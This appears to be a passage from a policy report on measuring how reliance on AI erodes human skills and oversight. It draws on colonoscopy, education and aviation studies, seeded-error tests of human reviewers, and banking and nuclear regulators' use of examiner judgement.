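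The radiologists have kept 80% of their earlier performance. If the AI failed today, the hospital would lose about 30% of the performance it now relies on. Someone who saw only the rise from 80 to 92 would miss both facts. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) uses the term "capability masking" for how good AI output can make an organisation appear to no longer need human ability.

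The two measures can move independently:

| Hospital | Unaided before | Unaided now | With AI now | Retention ratio | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 | 64 | 92 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Same staff, better AI | 80 | 64 | 98 | 0.80 | 35% |
| Same staff, poor AI | 80 | 64 | 66 | 0.80 | 3% |
| Skills intact, better AI | 80 | 80 | 98 | 1.00 | 18% |

A better AI widens the dependence gap without making anyone less skilled, and a poor one can leave almost no gap even though the staff have lost a fifth of their unaided performance. A manager planning for an outage next month needs the dependence gap, while one deciding whether to change the training needs the retention ratio.

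Both measures depend on how the test counts success. In the original example, correct readings fell by a fifth, from 80 to 64, but wrong ones rose by 80%, from 20 to 36. The contrast is greatest when people are very good at their job. If correct readings fall from 99 to 98, the retention ratio is 0.99, but errors double. The ratio also changes if the test corrects for guessing. If each scan needs only a yes or a no, a radiologist who guesses will get about 50 right, so a fall from 80 to 64 is a fall from 30 points above chance to 14. Measured above chance, the retention ratio is only 0.47.

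*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) recommends testing unaided ability after a delay and on unfamiliar problems, because people can do well during practice without learning anything that lasts.

### Why the ratio needs a control group

A retention ratio below 1 doesn't show that the AI caused the loss. The hospital may have cut the time for each scan, or the second set of scans may have been harder. To separate these causes, the supervisor needs a control group of similar radiologists who work under the same conditions without the AI. If their score falls from 80 to 72, their ratio is 0.90, and we can divide one ratio by the other:

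0.80 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.89

The AI then accounts for a loss of about 11%, not 20%.

A control group can also reveal a loss that the plain ratio doesn't show. Trainees whose scores rise from 60 to 66 while using AI have a ratio of 1.10, which indicates improvement. But if the scores of similar trainees without AI rose from 60 to 75, the AI users learned less than they would have without it.

A hospital that only wants to know how it would cope with an outage can measure the dependence gap without a control group. Patients would fare the same in an outage whether the AI had weakened the radiologists' skills or the radiologists had always been this weak without help.

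### What happened to doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

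In the three months or so before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The retention ratio is 0.79. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which gives a dependence gap of about 12%. A centre that only compared days with and without the AI would have concluded that the AI was helping, although even the aided rate was lower than the rate before the AI arrived. (After adjustment for differences between the patients, that last difference was not statistically significant.)

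The study had no control group of doctors who never used the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

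Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This is mildly reassuring, although advanced adenomas are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a difference.

The study also shows why a supervisor should report people's final performance as well as the retention ratio. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. Their retention ratios are 0.60 and 0.89, but both groups ended at the same rate. Part of the larger drop may be chance, because groups that score unusually high the first time tend to score closer to the average the next time.

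A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

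| Doctors | Before | With AI | After | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.96 |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.14 |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 1.01 |

None of the before-to-after changes was statistically significant. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice on average, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in that phase (one did only 14).

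Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing could explain the conflict with the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss might therefore come from a habit that fades once the AI is gone. In a stress test, the Polish conditions resemble the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian ones resemble a later stage, when people have had time to readjust. A supervisor should measure both stages. But the two studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

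Other evidence from colonoscopy also points away from a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which unaided detection rates did not decline after the AI was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later examinations, though the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence justifies testing a hospital's doctors but is too limited to predict the results.

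### People who never learned the skill

Experienced doctors can lose a skill they already have, but a student or new employee who relies on AI may never acquire it, so there is no earlier score to divide by. Researchers address this by randomly assigning people to learn with or without AI, then testing everyone without it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without any help. During the practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, based on the model GPT-4, and a third set of classes had a version that gave hints and held back the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*,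 gives the control group's averages and the effects of each chatbot, from which we can work out approximate scores out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | Exam score ÷ control group's | Drop from practice to exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | 1.00 | None |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | 0.83 | 37% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 | 0.99 | 51% |

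The last column is a rough version of the dependence gap, because the exam problems were similar to the practice problems but not the same. Users of the chatbot with hints did about as well in the exam as the control group, while users of the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse. Yet the chatbot with hints looks worst in the last column, so a school that wanted to protect its students' skills and chose by the dependence gap alone would have picked the ordinary chatbot.

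The ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Students also often just asked it for the answer and so missed the practice, which Bastani and colleagues think did more harm than its errors. A more accurate AI would not necessarily solve this. The students who did worse in the exam didn't think they had learned less, so a survey would have missed the harm.

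*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI users averaged 50% and the others 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a ratio of 0.75. The gap was largest in debugging, which matters especially for oversight because people who can't find faults in code can't check an AI's code either. The AI users did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

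Both studies report a loss of "17%", but the figures mean different things. The students lost about 5 points out of 100, which is 17% of the control group's score. The programmers lost 17 points, which is about 25% of the control group's score. (Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which works out at only 15 points out of 100.)

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The four programmers who left all the coding to it scored 39% on average, while the seven who only asked it about concepts scored 65%, nearly as much as the control group. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the seven may already have been better learners.

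Larger studies disagree about the overall effect. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports on trials with 1,222 people, who did worse and gave up more often once they no longer had the AI. But Fan also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) mentions an earlier study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17, in which access to a code generator did not harm learning. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about the whole population in either direction.

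A supervisor may see the same AI-assisted work from two people with very different skills. Yao (2026) makes this argument in *When the Scaffold Stays On* about competitive programmers, some of whom use AI to add to their practice and others to replace it. Yao's data suggest that contests held without AI help distinguish the two groups.

### Which skills pilots kept

Aviation faced the same question decades before today's AI, when autopilots and flight computers took over most of the work of flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

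The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though only two ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 missed by a wide margin the point where they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

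The study can't give a retention ratio, because nobody tested the same pilots before they got used to automation. But it suggests that a single score for "flying skill" would be misleading. An earlier study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found the same pattern in pilots who didn't fly for four months. Casner and colleagues note that the rules for pilots reflect this difference. A pilot is allowed to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but not by instruments after more than six months without practice.

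Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors. People who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills better than those who don't, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

### How to plant errors

For oversight, switching off the AI is the wrong test, because there is then nothing to oversee. A seeded-error test leaves the AI on.

Airport security is the established example. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who raise the alarm see a message that the threat was fictional, and those who let the bag through see a message identifying what they missed. Screeners know that the software does this but not when, and the airport can calculate how many of the inserted threats each screener finds.

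An insurer could test the clerks who review its AI system's decisions in much the same way:

1. The supervisor collects realistic errors, preferably copies of mistakes the system has made before, and decides which ones are serious enough to count.
2. Someone outside the team hides 20 of them among 480 ordinary decisions and keeps a list.
3. The clerks work as usual. The supervisor records which errors they flag, how long they take, and how many correct decisions they flag by mistake.
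4. The person with the list removes any planted error that gets through before it can affect a customer.
5. The supervisor calculates the share of planted errors that the clerks caught, and later repeats the test with new ones.

The mistaken flags matter because a clerk who rejects everything will catch every error. A clerk who catches 16 of the 20 errors but also flags 200 of the 480 ordinary decisions isn't necessarily better than one who catches 12.

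The test can also estimate how many real errors get past the clerks. Suppose the first clerk, who caught 60% of the planted errors, also found 18 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 18 are about 60% of the total:

18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 real errors, of which about 12 got through

If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, more than 12 got through.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If an AI system makes one serious error in every 1,000 decisions, a test with 20 errors in 500 decisions will probably overstate how vigilant the clerks are. The supervisor can reduce this problem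 by planting errors less often, but it will then take longer to get a reliable result.

Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to plant. So are missing options, such as a good proposal that an AI system left off a shortlist, because the reviewer has no wrong entry to flag.

### When nobody acts on the alarm

After noticing an error, people still have to diagnose it. Casner and colleagues also ran a kind of seeded-error test, in which they disabled the cockpit's warning system without telling the pilots and then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed the failures, but fewer checked the other instruments or worked out what was wrong.

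| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Wrong heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| Unreliable airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% |

With the slow altimeter, 75% of the pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, although all of them had noticed something was wrong. They would have scored nearly full marks on a test that measured only whether they noticed the problem.

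In an organisation, the later steps usually belong to other people. Suppose clerks catch 80% of the planted errors, report 75% of those they catch, and managers correct half of the reported ones in time:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30

The institution stops only 30% of the errors, although its clerks catch 80% in review. Training them more would hardly help, because the institution would stop only 37.5% even if they caught every error.

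To measure the later steps, the supervisor has to let some planted errors pass through the whole chain and record when somebody fixes them. Only a few people can know about the test, because managers who know have an incentive to respond better than usual. This is one reason to also look at real alarms from the past year, when nobody was being tested.

### Designing a test without the AI

An announced test measures what people can do at their best, perhaps after studying the manual. A surprise test is a better measure of what they can do on an ordinary day, but it can be dangerous in a hospital and may annoy the staff. One compromise is to announce that a test will take place within three months without giving the date. The scenario can also determine whether to give notice. If it is a sudden outage, two weeks' notice will make the staff look better prepared than they would be in a real one,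 but notice is realistic if the scenario is a supplier withdrawing its product.

A hospital also can't leave patients undiagnosed for the sake of a test. It can test doctors on recorded cases, or it can hide the AI's findings until the doctor has finished and reveal them before the patient leaves. The second method protects patients, but doctors who know the AI is running may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

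**Scale.** Testing people one at a time can miss a shortage of staff. Suppose an insurer has 10 clerks who each process 50 claims a day with AI and 10 without it, equally accurately. Their retention ratio for accuracy is 1, but without AI the insurer's daily output falls from 500 claims to 100. After a six-week outage (30 working days), it has a backlog of 12,000 claims. Finding this problem requires a test of the whole organisation, or at least a calculation like this one. An organisation can also perform better than its individual scores suggest, for instance if one experienced clerk can answer everyone else's questions.

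People get more practice at routine work, and the AI's failures may be worst in unusual cases. If 95% of cases are routine and staff get 90% of those right but only 30% of the rare ones, their overall score is still 87%. The supervisor should test enough rare cases to report them separately, even if that means including more than staff would normally see.

**Time to relearn.** If the radiologists score 64 on the first day without AI and 76 after six weeks, their retention ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so the loss looks more temporary than permanent. The supervisor should use new scans each time and test some of the staff only at the end, because taking the test is practice. How much the recovery counts depends on the scenario, since skills regained over six weeks would not help in a two-day outage.

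**Keeping the AI off.** Shen and Tamkin had to abandon their first recruitment platform because people ignored the ban on AI. In one pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in another pilot with stricter warnings. If people score 60 without AI and 90 with it, and a quarter of them secretly use it, their average rises to 67.5 and the test understates how much they depend on it. The researchers solved this by switching platforms and recording participants' screens. An employer can block the company's own AI system more easily than AI on an employee's phone.

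In the same pilots, only 60% of the group without AI finished the tasks in time, partly because they got stuck on basic Python syntax that had nothing to do with the new library. So the researchers added syntax hints to the main study. Similarly, a test of doctors or clerks should leave them the manuals, colleagues and ordinary software they would have in a real outage, so that it measures only the loss of the AI.

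Liu's results suggest that some people will give up on tasks they could once have finished. If six of ten people finish a task with an average score of 80 and the other four give up, the group's average is 48 when those four count as zero and 80 when they are left out. A supervisor who leaves them out will overstate the group's performance, and the overstatement will grow as more people give up.

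### Skills that no longer matter, and people with no baseline

A retention ratio counts every decline as a loss, even in a skill that nobody needs any more, such as a driver's ability to navigate by the stars, so someone has to decide which skills still matter. Shen and Tamkin made such a choice when they left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because programmers can easily look up syntax. They kept the questions on reading code and finding bugs, which people need to supervise an AI.

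The supervisor should choose the skills before the test. Otherwise, an organisation that gets a bad result can declare the skill obsolete. The ratio also does not measure new abilities. A radiologist who reads scans less well without the AI may have become much better at spotting when the AI is wrong, which only a seeded-error test would reveal.

People who have always worked with AI have no earlier score, so they have no retention ratio. Leaving them out can make an organisation's average look better than it should. Suppose half of a hospital's radiologists trained before the AI arrived and have kept 95% of their performance without it, and the other half never learned to read scans alone. The average ratio is 0.95, because only the first half have one. As the older radiologists retire, the average could stay at 0.95 until the last of them leaves, even though fewer and fewer of the hospital's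 radiologists can read scans without the AI.

For newcomers, the supervisor can measure the dependence gap, or compare their unaided scores with those of earlier recruits at the same stage of their careers. A randomized trial like the one in Turkey would be better, but an employer may not want to keep AI from half its new staff for a year. Otherwise, the supervisor can set a fixed standard, such as 75 correct scans out of 100, and check only whether people meet it. This shows whether the hospital could cope without the AI, even if nobody can say how much less skilled its staff are because of it.

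### Why an outage can't test beliefs or votes

Switching off the AI shows whether people can do a task without it on the day of the test, but it doesn't remove the beliefs they have already formed by using it. Someone who has spent years taking an assistant's view of a medical controversy will still hold that view during an outage. A supervisor can test whether this person is able to check a claim, but even a perfect score wouldn't show which of their existing beliefs they had checked.

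Political influence depends on other people and on rules, as well as on a person's own ability. In the city that let an AI system allocate its school places, an outage would show whether officials could still do the work by hand. They might do it perfectly by applying the AI's old criteria, which would give a retention ratio of 1 even though parents had no more say than before. Somebody would have to try to change those criteria to find out whether voters could, and a supervisor can't stage an election as a test.

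## Using supervisors' judgement in place of a score

A supervisor can judge how much say a city's voters still have by reading the city's contract with its AI supplier and asking councillors what happened the last time they wanted a change, even though she can't stage an election to test it. Bank supervisors have made similar judgements alongside their calculations for decades. Researchers have measured how often bank supervisors disagree, and American regulators have reduced the role of such judgements for reasons that are also relevant to AI.

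### Failing banks that had enough capital

In 2011 the Federal Reserve began an annual review of how large banks planned their capital. The review combined a quantitative stress test with examiners' judgement of the quality of each bank's own planning. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) lists what examiners looked for: whether the bank could identify and measure its risks, whether its assumptions were adequate, whether its board and internal controls kept the process sound, and whether it had left earlier problems unresolved. If they found serious weaknesses, the Federal Reserve could make a **qualitative objection**, which in practice stopped the bank from increasing its payouts to shareholders, however much capital it had.

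Four of the 30 banks failed this way in 2014. The table compares them with two other banks, using a capital ratio that the CET1 ratio has since replaced.

| Bank | Lowest ratio in the scenario (minimum 5%) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Failed on judgement |
| Santander's US unit | 7.9% | Failed on judgement |
| HSBC's US unit | 6.6% | Failed on judgement |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Failed on judgement |
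| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | Passed |
| Zions | 4.4% | Failed on the ratio |

Citigroup had trouble projecting its revenue and losses for large parts of its global business. The Federal Reserve explained that no single deficiency would have justified an objection, but that together they made the bank's planning unreliable. No rule set how many deficiencies would justify an objection. Examiners also considered that they had pointed out some of the problems before and the bank had not done enough about them.

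A bank could fix a low ratio much faster than an adverse judgement by supervisors. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs each initially fell below at least one of the required ratios, then passed after reducing their planned payouts. The banks that failed on supervisors' judgement had to improve their planning substantially and submit a new plan. Santander's US unit failed again in 2015 and 2016, both times together with a US unit of Deutsche Bank. In 2018 the Federal Reserve objected to the plan of DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, because of weak data, controls and forecasts (Federal Reserve, 2018). The company had easily cleared the capital test a week earlier, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Deutsche Bank’s US operations fail second leg of Fed stress tests* (2018).

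An AI stress test could have the same two parts. Suppose a hospital's doctors do well in a drill without the AI, but its managers can't list the departments that use AI and nobody has read the reports on the last two outages. The hospital would pass on its retention ratio, but an examiner might reasonably fail it because the doctors' good result may not hold after the next change of staff or software.

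### Why the Federal Reserve gave up the objection

The objection was meant to give banks a strong incentive to fix the poor risk management exposed by the financial crisis. By 2018, most banks met the Federal Reserve's expectations for capital planning or came close. Critics argued that an unexpected public failure could hurt a bank in the markets, and that examiners should raise such problems through ordinary supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019) mentions two commenters who wanted to keep the objection. One argued that it protected the integrity of the data that banks put into their stress test models. This is a strong argument, because bad data makes the resulting capital ratios unreliable.

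The Federal Reserve exempted less complex banks from the qualitative objection in 2017. In March 2019 its board voted 4–1 to limit the objection further, with Lael Brainard voting against. The change immediately exempted 13 of the 18 banks in that year's review, according to RegReport's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’* (2019). From 2021 the Federal Reserve could no longer use the objection against any bank, except some that had received one the year before.

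The Federal Reserve still saw some value in examiners' judgement. It credited the objection with improving banks' planning and moved the assessment into regular supervision, where the public can't see each bank's result. Secrecy would be harder to defend in a test of political agency, because the people who may have lost their influence also couldn't find out what the examiner thought.

### CAMELS and the narrowing of what counts

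American bank examiners have used a separate rating system for regular supervision since 1979. It is called CAMELS, after capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank an overall rating on the same scale. The overall rating isn't an average, and examiners can give some components more weight than others. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026), which coordinates the agencies that use CAMELS, reports that management has influenced overall ratings more than any other component, particularly in recent years.

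Banks have complained about this. In May 2026 the FFIEC proposed removing an instruction to give management "special consideration". Under the proposal, weak risk management would generally lead to a management rating of 3 or worse only if it created a material financial risk. In August two of the agencies finalised standards that direct examiners towards such risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). On 4 December the FFIEC announced its final revisions to CAMELS, which have the same focus. The revisions are a recommendation, and examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency will keep using the existing system until their agency adopts them (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*).

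The May proposal would also delete "management depth and succession" from the factors that examiners consider. Of all the CAMELS factors, this one probably comes closest to covering a loss of skills. Examiners could use it to ask who would run a process if the AI failed, or who would replace the last person able to run it. If the agencies adopt the deletion, examiners could still ask, but the answers would be less likely to affect the rating unless money were at risk.

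The FFIEC accepts that banks may neglect practices that no longer affect their ratings and that some neglected problems could become serious later, but it expects the harm to be modest. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of trouble. The case of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, supports this argument. According to Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, examiners had given the bank a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, and the 3 lowered its overall rating to unsatisfactory. A formula that used only the other five components would have rated the bank satisfactory. But one correct warning doesn't show that examiners are usually right about management.

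### Two procedures for problems without the usual number

In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack that got past all preventive measures and damaged the databases of each bank's main systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. Supervisors also made 28 of them carry out a real recovery test and visited those banks to check the evidence. They gave each bank feedback and used it in the bank's annual supervisory review, but the results did not directly change how much capital they expected the bank to hold. The central bank published only general findings, including that banks had recovery plans but still needed to improve.

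This design would suit an AI outage well. A health ministry could send a questionnaire to 100 hospitals and pick 25 at random for a day without AI. If 20 of the 25 wrote that they could cope but only 12 of those 20 did, the ministry should expect roughly 40% of the other 75 hospitals' claims that they could cope to be wrong.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more formal procedure. When its inspectors find a problem at a power plant, staff normally estimate how much it raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and this determines a colour:

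| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Some problems don't fit the risk models, or would take too long to model. For these, the commission wrote Appendix M of its significance determination process, which uses qualitative criteria. Staff first work out a worst case from whatever information they have, and if even that would be Green, they can stop. Otherwise they describe the problem under a list of headings and a panel of managers chooses the colour. Most of the headings have a natural equivalent for the city that lets AI allocate its school places:

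| Question about a nuclear plant | Question about the city |
|---|---|
| Do other layers of protection remain? | Would anyone besides the reviewing official notice a bad allocation? |
| How much safety margin is left? | How many more staff could leave before nobody can do the job by hand? |
| Does the problem affect other equipment? | Do other services depend on the same AI system? |
| How badly degraded is the component? | How much of the process can staff still carry out? |
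| How long has the problem existed? | When did staff last do it themselves? |
| Could operators recover in time? | Could a new council change the criteria before the next school year? |

A White from the panel leads to the same kind of follow-up as a White from the risk model, even though it doesn't correspond to any calculated probability, because the colour helps determine how closely the commission inspects the plant afterwards. An AI supervisor could also define ratings by the follow-up they lead to. A White for skills and a White for political agency would then mean that both problems deserve the same amount of official attention. Officials would still be comparing two different harms, but they already have to do that when they decide where to send their inspectors.

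### How often bank examiners disagree

Under US law, many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on their condition, so neither group should systematically see banks in worse shape. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the CAMELS ratings that the two groups gave the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, an earlier version of the paper covered 15 years of examinations of banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

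Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The two groups differed on every rating component, most of all on management. State examiners' leniency probably did harm, because states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff, but found no evidence of corruption.

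Individual examiners differ as well. *Noisy Experts?* studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Two examiners never rated the same bank at the same time, so the study predicted each rating from the bank's accounts, the state and the date, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiner's discretion. Some of that discretion reflects information that isn't in the accounts. But examiners rotate between banks more or less at random, so if one consistently gives harsher ratings than predicted, the cause is probably the examiner rather than the banks.

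In simulations, a bank that would otherwise get a 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory rating (3 or worse) because of who examined it, and a 5.0% chance of getting a 1. A bank that deserved a 2 at ten examinations in a row, each with a different examiner, would have about a 35% chance of at least one unsatisfactory rating (1 − 0.958¹⁰). Banks rated one point worse because they drew a harsher examiner raised their capital by about 24% of the typical level within a year and cut their lending growth.

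Examiners gave about half of the total weight to management, the most subjective component. They differed in how they weighted the other components, so two examiners could agree on all six component ratings and still disagree on the bank's overall rating. The same could easily happen in an AI test. Two examiners might agree that a hospital's doctors have kept their skills and that its oversight is poor, but disagree on whether the hospital passes.

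Discretion still helped predict which banks would get into trouble, and the ratings did better than a simple formula based on the accounts. But the examiners who used the most discretion predicted no better than the others, and reweighting the six components predicted changes in loan performance better than the examiners' own overall ratings did. This suggests that supervisors should keep examiners' judgement of each component but limit how freely examiners combine those judgements into an overall rating.

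Examiners of AI harms would probably disagree with each other more than bank examiners do. Bank examiners have at least a year of on-the-job training, a shared manual and detailed accounts, and nobody has yet built the equivalent for political agency.

### Writing the criteria down

Written criteria modestly reduce disagreement. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith studied American judges before and after the federal sentencing guidelines took effect. The expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9.

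Vague criteria only shift the disagreement to what the words mean. In *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, Campbell (2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all warned that the new CAMELS proposal didn't clearly define "material financial risk". The criterion "Voters retain adequate control" would have the same problem. A better one is "A new council could change the allocation rules within 12 months, using staff the city already employs". Examiners could still disagree about whether a city meets it, but they would know which facts to look for.

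Precise criteria can also exclude harms that nobody expected. The FFIEC proposal would sensibly let examiners consider an unlisted factor that is critical to the assessment, in exceptional circumstances or when business practices change, as long as they write down why. AI examiners would probably need this exception often at first, and their written explanations would help the agency improve the list of factors.

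### Rating first and discussing later

Suppose three examiners each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a hospital that should fail. If they decide independently and the majority wins, the hospital passes wrongly only about 10% of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If the two junior examiners wait for the senior one to speak and then agree, the chance is back to 20%.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports something similar among 144 students who estimated facts such as crime statistics. When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but as a group they didn't become more accurate.

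Discussion can still help when it comes after independent ratings. The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and a percentage for how likely the range is to contain the truth.
2. The experts see all the answers without names and discuss why they differ.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
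4. A facilitator combines the second estimates, often with a simple average.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues asked 76 participants, in eight groups, to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and later compared the predictions with the actual results. The groups' combined estimates were nearly always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved them further, partly because it clarified what the questions meant.

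The protocol works best when the answer is a quantity. A panel could estimate how many weeks a new council would need to change the allocation rules, or how many of 20 planted errors the insurance clerks would catch after another year with the AI. If the experts give labels instead, as in the Dutch method, the facilitator should report the median and the spread.

### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

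The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which the facilitator knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a best guess and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. If an expert's ranges contain the true value on 18 of 20 questions, her confidence is about right. If they contain it on only 9, she is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well just by giving enormous ones.

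Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. For each of 33 professional studies, they set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and scored the combined answers on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combined accuracy with how narrow the ranges were. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone.

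Test questions for AI harms could come from the results of past drills. Experts could estimate how many scans a hospital's radiologists read correctly without AI, or how long an insurer took to clear its backlog. But an expert who is good at predicting radiologists' scores may be a poor judge of whether a council has lost control of its schools policy. If the test questions are mostly about skills, the method could give the political scientists on the panel hardly any weight on the harm they know best.

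### Reasons and appeals

In 2014, the Federal Reserve published a short explanation for each bank it failed on judgement. For example, it said that RBS Citizens had trouble estimating its losses under stress. By contrast, only a bank's directors and senior managers learn its CAMELS ratings.

Having to explain a decision doesn't always improve it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. People who know their audience's views tend to shift towards them. So an examiner should write down her reasons before she hears what the minister or the hospital's managers hope for.

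A plant operator can respond to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's preliminary colour before the decision is final, and may be able to appeal afterwards. American banks can also appeal their ratings, but the law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that few do.

An appeal also brings in another person who may be wrong. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, estimates that judges disagree in at least 17% of cases, which is a lot when they approve only 14% on average. Judges made better decisions as they gained experience and worse ones when they had more work. An agency that assigns appeals to a few overworked staff may replace one arbitrary rating with another.

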